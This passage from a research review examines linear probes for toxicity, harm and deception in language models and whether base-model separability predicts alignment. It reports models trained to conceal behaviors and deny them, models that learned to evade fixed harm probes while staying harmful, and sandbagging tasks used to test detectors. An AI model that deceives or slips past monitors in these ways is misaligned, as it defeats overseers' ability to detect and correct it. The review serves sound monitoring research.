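It is less clear that DPO used the model's ability to recognize toxicity. The training prompts were ordinary Wikipedia sentences, yet the shift also appeared on prompts chosen to provoke toxicity. DPO may have taught the model to add nearly the same offset whatever the input, which wouldn't require separating toxic text from harmless text. Measuring the shift on harmless prompts would help test this. The preference data may also have favored the result, because the researchers used the same probe to steer GPT-2 into writing the toxic continuations that DPO then penalized.

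Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) later revised the explanation in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, after testing GPT-2 medium and three newer models. In each base model, they set the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons to their average values after DPO. If DPO worked mainly by quieting these neurons, this should have reproduced most of its effect. It reproduced 24% in GPT-2, 17% in Mistral 7B and only about 3% in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B.

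Yang and colleagues found that DPO slightly changed the activations of nearly all neurons. Just over half then contributed less along the probe's toxicity direction, while the rest contributed more, for a small net reduction. Copying only the changes that reduced toxicity matched or exceeded DPO's effect in two models and came close in the other two, partly because this left out the changes that worked in the opposite direction. The revised account keeps the toxicity direction but drops the idea that a few neurons control toxic output. The earlier reversal with seven neurons is consistent with this account, because a neuron can cause toxic text when amplified tenfold without being the main way DPO prevents it.

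The study also allows a small comparison between base models, because all four received DPO with the same kind of preference data. The loss in the next table is the average prediction error on Wikipedia text.

| Base model | Toxicity before | Toxicity after DPO | Share removed | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 61% | 0.07 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 50% | 0.54 |
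| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 62% | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 51% | 0.75 |

GPT-2 is by far the smallest and oldest of the four, but DPO removed about as much of its toxicity as it did for Mistral, with much less damage. If larger models separate toxicity better, as they do some other concepts, separability would have predicted the opposite. However, the preference pairs appear to be the ones GPT-2 generated for the earlier study. Training on them should disturb GPT-2 less than the other models, so the comparison is only weak evidence against the proposal.

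### Which features fine-tuning uses

Suppose every toxic text in a fine-tuning dataset contains a curse word and no harmless text does. The model could learn to avoid toxicity or just cursing. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a model's existing representations determine which of two such features it learns. This is the closest earlier test of the proposal's general idea.

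Researchers built 20 datasets in which models had to classify English sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. Each dataset paired a target feature, such as a verb agreeing with its subject, with a shortcut, such as the sentence starting with "often". In most of the 2,000 training sentences, the two features were both present or both absent. They then varied the share of sentences with only the shortcut, from 0% to 50%, and recorded the smallest share at which the model classified almost perfectly. To measure how easily a model could extract each feature, they used the number of bits needed to transmit that feature's labels.

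The easier the target was to extract relative to the shortcut, the less evidence the model needed to learn the target. The rank correlation between relative ease and the evidence required was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. The target's own difficulty correlated more weakly with the evidence required, at 0.44, 0.14, 0.48 and −0.08 for the same models.

For harm, this suggests comparing the separability of toxicity with that of likely shortcuts, such as profanity, slang or mentions of minority groups. A base model may have no advantage if toxicity and the shortcuts are all easier to detect in it. Fine-tuning might need fewer examples to teach the right distinction to a base model in which toxicity is less separable but still easier to detect than any shortcut.

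Lovering and colleagues computed their predictor, the number of bits, by training classifiers with all of the model's weights free to change. This is closer to fine-tuning than ordinary probing is, so part of the correlation may come from one kind of fine-tuning predicting another. A linear probe on fixed activations might predict less well. The researchers compared features within each model rather than comparing base models, and they note that they haven't established that a feature's ease of extraction causes a model to use it.

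Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, studied text generation, which is closer to alignment than sentence classification is. They trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews, rewarding positive text when the prompt contained a target feature and negative text when it didn't. Here too, the model relied more on the target when it was easier to extract than the shortcut. With the easiest targets, the model earned high rewards on prompts containing only the shortcut, even without such examples in training. For three harder targets, these examples had to make up 1%, 5% and 50% of the training data to achieve the same result. The results exclude runs in which training failed on the simplest prompts.

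This is better evidence than the perceptron argument because the model had to act on the feature. But changing the sentiment of a film review is easy for GPT-2, and each experiment had only one shortcut. Real preference data contains many features that could explain why people prefer one reply to another.

A model can also represent a feature long before it favors that feature in fine-tuning. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) tested whether RoBERTa models pretrained on different amounts of data prefer grammatical rules or surface patterns when both fit the fine-tuning examples equally well. The models learned to represent the grammatical features with little pretraining data, but needed far more before they preferred them. If toxicity behaves similarly, probe accuracy could level off early in pretraining while the base model keeps getting easier to align. *Probing as Quantifying the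 Inductive Bias of Pre-trained Representations* (2021) proposes measuring this kind of preference, not only whether a probe can extract a feature.

### Separable weights

In their deletion experiments, Orgad and colleagues studied the separability of weights, not activations. To choose which weights to delete, they estimated how much each one contributed to harmful replies, and spared any that were also important for ordinary tasks. Deleting weights selected using one type of harm, such as writing malware, also reduced other types, such as hate speech. A similar attempt to remove factual knowledge failed, which suggests that the method doesn't make every ability look separable.

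Orgad and colleagues found that the weights responsible for harmful output were much less separable in pretrained models than in aligned ones. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, the aligned version lost more of its harmful output for a given loss of accuracy on factual questions. The researchers also tested successive versions of OLMo 3 7B, from the base model through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. Up to and including SFT, most of the separability depended on refusals and disappeared when they blocked refusals. From DPO onward, they could reduce harmful output even with refusals blocked. An instruction-tuned Mistral model without explicit safety training showed no such separability, so instruction tuning alone was not enough. Orgad and colleagues note that a controlled experiment would be needed to distinguish the effect of alignment from that of additional training.

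Two concepts can be separable in a model's activations but not in its weights. Suppose a layer has two neurons. Neuron A adds (1, 1) to the output and neuron B adds (1, −1), where the first number measures how much toxic words are promoted and the second how much medical words are. Toxic text activates A and B at strengths 1 and 1, so the output is (2, 0). Medical text activates them at 1 and −1, so the output is (0, 2). A probe on these strengths separates the two kinds of text perfectly, but deleting either neuron halves both the toxic and the medical output. Further training could give each subject its own neuron without making the probe more accurate.

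Alignment raised Llama 3.1 8B's already high probe scores only slightly but made its weights much easier to separate. Pretraining therefore produces most of the separability of activations, while alignment seems to produce most of the separability of weights. Only the separability of activations is likely to help a developer choose a base model.

The distinction isn't complete, because some models released as base models already refuse harmful requests. Orgad and colleagues found that the pretrained Qwen models did this and had more separable weights than other pretrained models. Across models, separability correlated strongly with refusal. If early exposure to refusals also makes activations more separable, such base models might get high probe scores and respond well to alignment only because they were already partly aligned. A test of the prediction claim should therefore measure each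 base model's refusal rate as well as its output toxicity.

### Separability during fine-tuning

Two studies from 2026 measured activations before and after fine-tuning, and their results seem to conflict. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on ordinary instructions mixed with varying proportions of malicious examples. The model's harmfulness score was 3.07 with no malicious examples, 40.38 with 5%, and 50.96 with 20%. The separation between malicious and harmless prompts fell in most layers, and fell further with more malicious examples.

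They then tried to restore the separation while compressing the model. They trained the compression settings to keep harmless activations close to their original values and push malicious ones toward the side of the boundary where the aligned model had placed them. In the model trained with 5% malicious data, separation rose across most layers and the harmfulness score fell from 40.38 to 7.88. MMLU accuracy fell by less than one point.

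This is some evidence of a causal link, because changing the activations changed the model's behavior. But the researchers pushed malicious prompts toward a region where the aligned model refuses, as well as further from harmless prompts. A push of the same size in the opposite direction could also separate malicious from harmless prompts, but there is little reason to expect it to restore refusals.

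The loss of separation may also come from the model refusing less, rather than from a weaker concept of harm. An aligned chat model responds to most malicious prompts in the same way, so their activations form a compact cluster. If the model complies instead, its answers differ from prompt to prompt, which should scatter the activations. Tan and colleagues' plots fit this explanation, since the activations for malicious prompts became more scattered after harmful fine-tuning and compact again after the repair.

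*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trained models to avoid activations that probes classified as harmful or dishonest. The harmfulness experiments used Llama 3 8B Instruct with its refusals removed and a Mistral 7B model without safety training. When the probes stayed fixed, the models quickly learned to move their activations across the probes' decision boundary while still giving harmful answers. Updating the probes during training substantially reduced harmful output, although many replies became garbled. The same method raised Qwen3 14B's honesty score from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, and its replies were coherent.

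After training the models with updated probes, the researchers fitted new linear probes and tested them on held-out texts. For harmfulness, the AUROC went from 0.88 to between 0.85 and 0.87 in Mistral, and from 0.89 to between 0.87 and 0.90 in Llama. For dishonesty, it stayed at 0.98 or 0.99. The models' behavior had changed a great deal, but linear probes could still detect both concepts almost as well as before.

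The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because they trained models toward opposite goals and measured different things. Tan and colleagues used prompts to compare the distance between class averages with the overall spread. The probe-training study tested whether any linear boundary could still separate harmful from harmless completions. Harmful fine-tuning could scatter the activations in many directions and still leave one direction along which a new probe works well. The results would conflict only if new probes failed after harmful fine-tuning, which researchers could check by applying both measures to both sets of models.

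With the fixed probes, training changed the scores without making the answers safe, so probe scores are an unreliable stand-in for behavior. For harmfulness, the probes' accuracy before training also didn't predict how well the training would work. A single linear probe and a set of 16 nonlinear probes detected harmful text about equally well at the start, but training against the set reduced harmful output more for the same loss of ability.

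## Whether probes for harm and deception generalize

A separability score describes how a base model represents one set of texts. It reflects a general concept of harm only if a probe fitted to those texts also works on others. Probes for harmful requests and for deception often fail on other texts, while probes for toxicity seem to generalize better.

### Harmful requests from new sources

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) fitted probes to the last-token activations of seven chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe learned to separate Alpaca's ordinary instructions from one of two collections of harmful prompts, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. On held-out prompts from the same sources, accuracy was at least 98.8%. On AdvBench and HarmBench, two other collections of harmful requests, it ranged from 0% to 43.4%. On Dolly, another collection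 of ordinary instructions, it was 79% to 95%, so the probes mostly classified unfamiliar prompts as harmless.

A misplaced boundary alone is unlikely to explain the results, although it could produce low accuracy on the new collections because each contains only one class. In 9 of the 14 combinations of model and training data, the probe flagged a larger share of Dolly's harmless instructions than of HarmBench's harmful requests. Format may be a better explanation, since ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca, HarmBench and AdvBench consist mostly of instructions.

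To test whether the probes relied on the form of a prompt, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in malicious prompts but keep the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts as malicious, and in a two-dimensional plot of the activations, the harmless prompts clustered with the malicious originals. When GPT-4o reworded the harmless prompts to remove the typical phrasing, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless.

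The plot shows only the two directions with the most variance, so harm could still be separable along another one. Three of the models could recognize harm, because they correctly classified 96.5% to 100% of prompts when asked directly whether each prompt was safe. Training didn't require the probes to distinguish harmful prompts from safe ones, since the harmless examples didn't include prompts phrased like the malicious ones.

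Probes also generalized poorly in base models. In the three that Wang and colleagues tested, probes were 99.2% to 99.6% accurate on the original sources but only 33% to 47% accurate on AdvBench. Probes on the chat versions were 34% to 43% accurate on AdvBench, so post-training neither caused nor fixed the poor generalization.

A score from a single pair of datasets can therefore rank base models by the wrong property. Suppose harmful and harmless prompts differ in both phrasing and harm, and a model represents these along two independent dimensions, each with a standard deviation of 1. In model A, the class means are 6 apart on phrasing and 1 apart on harm. In model B, they are 4 and 3 apart. The best linear probe combines both dimensions:

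$$d'_A = \sqrt{6^2 + 1^2} \approx 6.1 \qquad d'_B = \sqrt{4^2 + 3^2} = 5$$

If all prompts have the same phrasing, only the harm dimension is useful, so d′ is 1 for model A and 3 for model B. Under the bell-curve assumption, the best possible accuracies are 69% for model A and 93% for model B. Model A looks more separable in the original sample only because the phrasing differs, and a larger sample from the same sources would still rank it first.

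As with toxicity probes, the remedy is to test on a second source that contains both harmful and harmless prompts in the same style.

### Toxicity across three corpora

*Simple Text Detoxification by Identifying a Linear Toxic Subspace* (Wang, Sudhakar and Ji, 2021) found much better transfer for toxicity in BERT, a model with pretraining but no safety training. The texts came from Wikipedia discussions, the Civil Comments platform and RealToxicityPrompts. For each toxic sentence, the researchers masked the most toxic words one at a time until a classifier's estimated probability of toxicity fell below 25%. They subtracted the masked sentence's embedding from the original's to get a toxic direction for that sentence. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, to summarize these differences in seven directions per corpus.

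If toxicity has similar directions in every corpus, removing the directions found in one corpus should also hide toxicity in another. Removing directions found in the Wikipedia corpus reduced the number of toxic comments flagged by a classifier trained on Civil Comments from 834 of 1,000 to 3. Removing the same directions reduced the count on RealToxicityPrompts from 890 to 37. Directions from RealToxicityPrompts transferred less well, and removing them reduced detections on Wikipedia from 867 to 170.

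These numbers probably overstate the transfer. The same classifier, trained on Wikipedia comments, chose which words to mask in all three corpora, which would make the directions more alike. The researchers also didn't train new classifiers after the removal. The removal may have moved every sentence to the harmless side of the old boundary without erasing the difference between toxic and harmless ones.

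Still, toxicity is a favorable case because it is largely visible in the words, whereas a request for help with a crime may contain only ordinary ones. Masking a few words was usually enough to change the classifier's output, and the masked sentences' embeddings stayed close to the originals, with average cosine similarities of 0.94 to 0.97. Insults and curse words recur across websites, so a direction that represents them will work on many corpora.

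Transfer may be worse between corpora of implicit hate speech like ToxiGen, where individual words give less away.

### False statements and dishonest ones

Deception is harder to detect than toxicity because the same sentence can be honest or dishonest, depending on what the writer believes. A flat-earther who writes that the Earth is flat is wrong but honest, while a geographer who writes the same sentence for money is lying. If someone pays the flat-earther to write that the Earth is round, he writes a true statement that he believes is false. People can also deceive using only true statements, by leaving out important facts.

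A probe trained on true and false statements learns to separate them by accuracy, while a deception probe has to separate them by the speaker's beliefs and intentions. Falsehood and deception usually coincide in training data, because the easiest way to produce a lie is to have a speaker who knows the facts say something false.

Deception is harder to define for a base model, because it learns to continue text by many different speakers. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, note that a pretrained model can imitate both a climate scientist and a conspiracy theorist, and that post-training then teaches it a default assistant persona. They define a lie as a statement that contradicts what this assistant believes. That definition works for a chat model but not for a base model, which has no default assistant. To measure deception in a base model,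 researchers would have to specify whose beliefs count in each text.

By this reasoning, the truthfulness probes that Qian and colleagues fitted throughout Amber's pretraining are evidence that the model represented which answers are true, but they provide little evidence about whether it represented a speaker's intent to deceive.

### Probes for strategic deception

*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025) tried to detect intent directly. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), Goldowsky-Dill's team told a model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then inserted the same factual statement as its reply. They discarded the last five tokens, leaving "The blue whale is the" without the end of the sentence. They then trained a linear classifier to identify which instruction the model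 had received. Because the remaining words are the same in both cases, the probe can't succeed by distinguishing true statements from false ones.

The probe worked well on quite different behavior, with AUROCs above 0.96 for tasks such as concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming on tests. At a threshold meant to give 1% false alarms, it reportedly caught at least 96% of deceptive replies. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) replicated the method and found that the released code set this threshold from individual tokens instead of whole replies. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive replies in role-play scenarios. The correction doesn't affect the AUROCs.

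Broader tests revealed more serious problems. Natarajan and colleagues applied the original design to ten deception datasets, using the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, and got an average AUROC of 0.689. On one part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict facts they can otherwise state, AUROC was 0.374, worse than chance. Yet when they trained a separate probe on each dataset, AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Honest and deceptive replies were almost perfectly separable within most datasets, but the original design didn't produce a direction that worked across them.

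They also trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and tokens. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in the probes' performance, while the choice of layer explained 2.7%. If researchers used a deception probe to compare base models, the results could likewise depend heavily on which instructions they chose.

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) found similar failures in four Gemma 3 chat models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The three kinds of data were role-play, MASK, and false answers given on instruction. Probes trained and tested on the same kind had AUROCs of 0.98 or higher in every model. But probes trained on role-play and tested on MASK scored 0.854 in the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.222 in the 27-billion-parameter model. The same probes scored 0.982 and 1.00 on role-play, so their role-play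 scores did not predict the difference on MASK.

Probes trained on instructed lies may detect the instruction more than the lie. In 29% to 41% of the replies that Kumar labeled deceptive, the model had answered correctly despite the instruction to lie. In the two models where he checked, the probe separated these replies from honest ones just as well as it separated false answers from honest ones. The probe could be detecting an intention to deceive, but it could equally well be recognizing the prompt.

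Kumar concludes that deception doesn't lie along a single direction, because the direction of greatest variance gave AUROCs of only 0.61 to 0.80. This is a misleading test of linear separability, since his full logistic regression probes also project activations onto a single direction and reached at least 0.998 on instructed lies. The probes' failure to transfer is better evidence against a universal deception direction.

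### Lies learned in training

All these probes were tested on prompts that tell or pressure a model to deceive. Cooney and colleagues also tested probes on lies that a model had learned through fine-tuning. They made 13 variants of two Qwen chat models, each trained to conceal a behavior. For example, one kind assumed that the user was female but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The models reasoned in writing before they answered, so the researchers could check that reasoning for evidence that the models knew their denials were false.

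The table compares three detectors on prompted and trained lying. Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on lies and accuracy on honest replies.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and deceptive instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
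| Answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The instruction-based probe's balanced accuracy fell almost to chance, but its AUROC was still 0.75, so part of its failure comes from the threshold. The type of lie also contributed, because the probe did poorly even when the gender denials came from prompting instead of fine-tuning, with an AUROC of 0.68. The "did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.90 on the prompted denials, which suggests that fine-tuning itself made the lies harder for that probe to detect.

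Failures like these are hard to interpret if the model isn't lying. A model trained to deny a fact may come to believe the denial, or may repeat it without representing the fact. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven earlier families of models trained to deceive and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they supposedly concealed. This also weakens the evidence from earlier benchmarks, including *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025), where detectors were near chance in many settings. In one *Liars' Bench* dataset, an automated reviewer disagreed with 34% of the labels that marked responses by Llama 3.3 70B as lies.

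The study also compares many models, which is rare in this literature. Across 31 chat models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, detectors worked better on prompted lies in more capable models. Rank correlations between detection performance and a general capability index ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. As with the trends in model size, a detection score would partly reflect general capability, which developers already know.

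The rankings also depended on the probe. Gemma 4 31B had a balanced accuracy of 0.95 with the instruction-based probe, tied for the highest of all the models, but 0.68 with the "did you lie?" probe, tied for the lowest. These scores include errors from the choice of threshold, and they are a poor basis for saying that deception is more separable in one model than in another.

None of these deception studies measured a model before instruction tuning. Cooney and colleagues use "base models" to mean the chat models from which they made their deceptive variants.

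### Repairing probes with better contrasts

People who favor probes can reply that these failures come from narrow training data, and that better contrasting examples would isolate the right concept. Kumar's results support this for changes in style. When his largest model answered in slang or like a pirate, probes trained on ordinary replies did no better than chance. After he added examples in four styles to the training data, average AUROC on four other styles was 0.983 in the largest model and 0.979 in the 4-billion-parameter one. But the added examples varied the model's writing style, not its reason for deceiving, so they don't show that adding examples would also work across kinds of deception.

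Von Klinski and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They gave three chat models 15 personas with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and collected 8,916 answers. In one test, the truthful answers followed an ordinary assistant prompt and the false ones followed a persona prompt. A probe could pass this test just by recognizing the prompt, so in a second test both kinds of answer followed the same persona prompt.

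In a third test, the true answers broke the prompt's instructions and the false ones followed them. For example, when the prompt asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, the true answer was "(13)" and the false answer was "[11]". The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. A value below 0.5 means the probe tended to score false answers as more truthful than true ones.

| Training data for the probe | Different prompts | Same persona prompt | Truth against obedience |
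|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Facts plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The last row is the researchers' own probe. Its training data included questions where the prompt ordered the model to answer incorrectly. The correct answer then went against the prompt and was very unlikely, so the probe couldn't rely on obedience or likelihood instead of truth. Its perfect score in the last column is unsurprising, because the researchers designed the training data to remove that shortcut. The persona result is more impressive, since the training data contained no such personas. The probe's AUROC was at least 0.900 on both persona tests for all three models.

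But the repaired probe tracks factual truth, not deceptive intent. It classifies a flat-earther's sincere statement as a lie because the statement contradicts the assistant's beliefs. That may suit a developer monitoring for misinformation, but it wouldn't separate an honest mistake from deliberate deception. The researchers also suspect that other shortcuts remain. In Gemma 4 31B, the "did you lie?" probe passed all their tests for known shortcuts but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the same persona prompt.

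Other attempts to fix the probes helped less. Natarajan and colleagues wrote instructions for particular kinds of deception, such as concealment or dishonesty under pressure. Choosing the best of these for each dataset raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797, but they chose after seeing the results, which inflates the gain. A single probe chosen in advance on a small validation set reached 0.721. When Cooney and colleagues tried more varied training instructions on prompted lies, the median balanced accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.81.

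Most of these repairs also require a model to follow instructions, which base models don't do reliably. Short stories that state what a character believes and then have the character speak could suit base models better. Researchers could vary whether the statement is true independently of whether the character believes it, and test whether the model separates lies from honest mistakes.

### Directions before and after post-training

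Post-training might change the direction a probe identifies, even if the probe works on new data. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared directions in Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training. For truthfulness, they took the difference between the average activations for true and false statements on five topics, then used it to classify statements on a sixth. In the chat model, the base model's direction was about as accurate as the chat model's own, with differences from −2.3 to +3.8 percentage points. The two directions also steered the chat model between answering "TRUE" and "FALSE" about equally well. Results for Mistral 7B were similar.

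A base model's score can be misleading even when its direction still works after post-training. On statements about cities, the base model's direction was 81% accurate on the base model's activations and 96% accurate on the chat model's. Post-training made the statements easier to separate along that existing direction, and the base model's score didn't indicate how much easier.

Refusal gave a very different result. The researchers subtracted the average activations for harmless prompts from Alpaca from those for harmful prompts from AdvBench. They removed the resulting direction from the chat model's activations on harmful requests to stop it refusing, and added it on harmless requests to make it refuse. The table shows how often the chat model refused with directions taken from three stages of training.

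| Source of the direction | Harmful requests, direction removed | Harmless requests, direction added |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 98% | 0% |
| Chat model | 1% | 100% |
| Model after SFT only | 36% | 98% |
| Base model | 95% | 8% |

The base model's direction had almost no effect on the chat model, although it made the SFT model refuse 85% of harmless requests. Du and colleagues describe this as a change in the refusal direction, but they computed the direction by contrasting harmful with harmless prompts, which is also how researchers look for a harm direction in a base model. A direction found that way in the base model mostly failed to control the behavior that safety training later produced.

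That weakens the case for predicting alignment from the base model, though the datasets may be part of the reason. The truthfulness statements follow fixed templates and vary little except in whether they are true. AdvBench and Alpaca differ in much more than harm, so the base model's direction may have reflected the style of the prompts. Repeating the transfer test with directions from matched prompts, such as those in XSTest, would show whether a base model's concept of harm carries over as well as its concept of truth.
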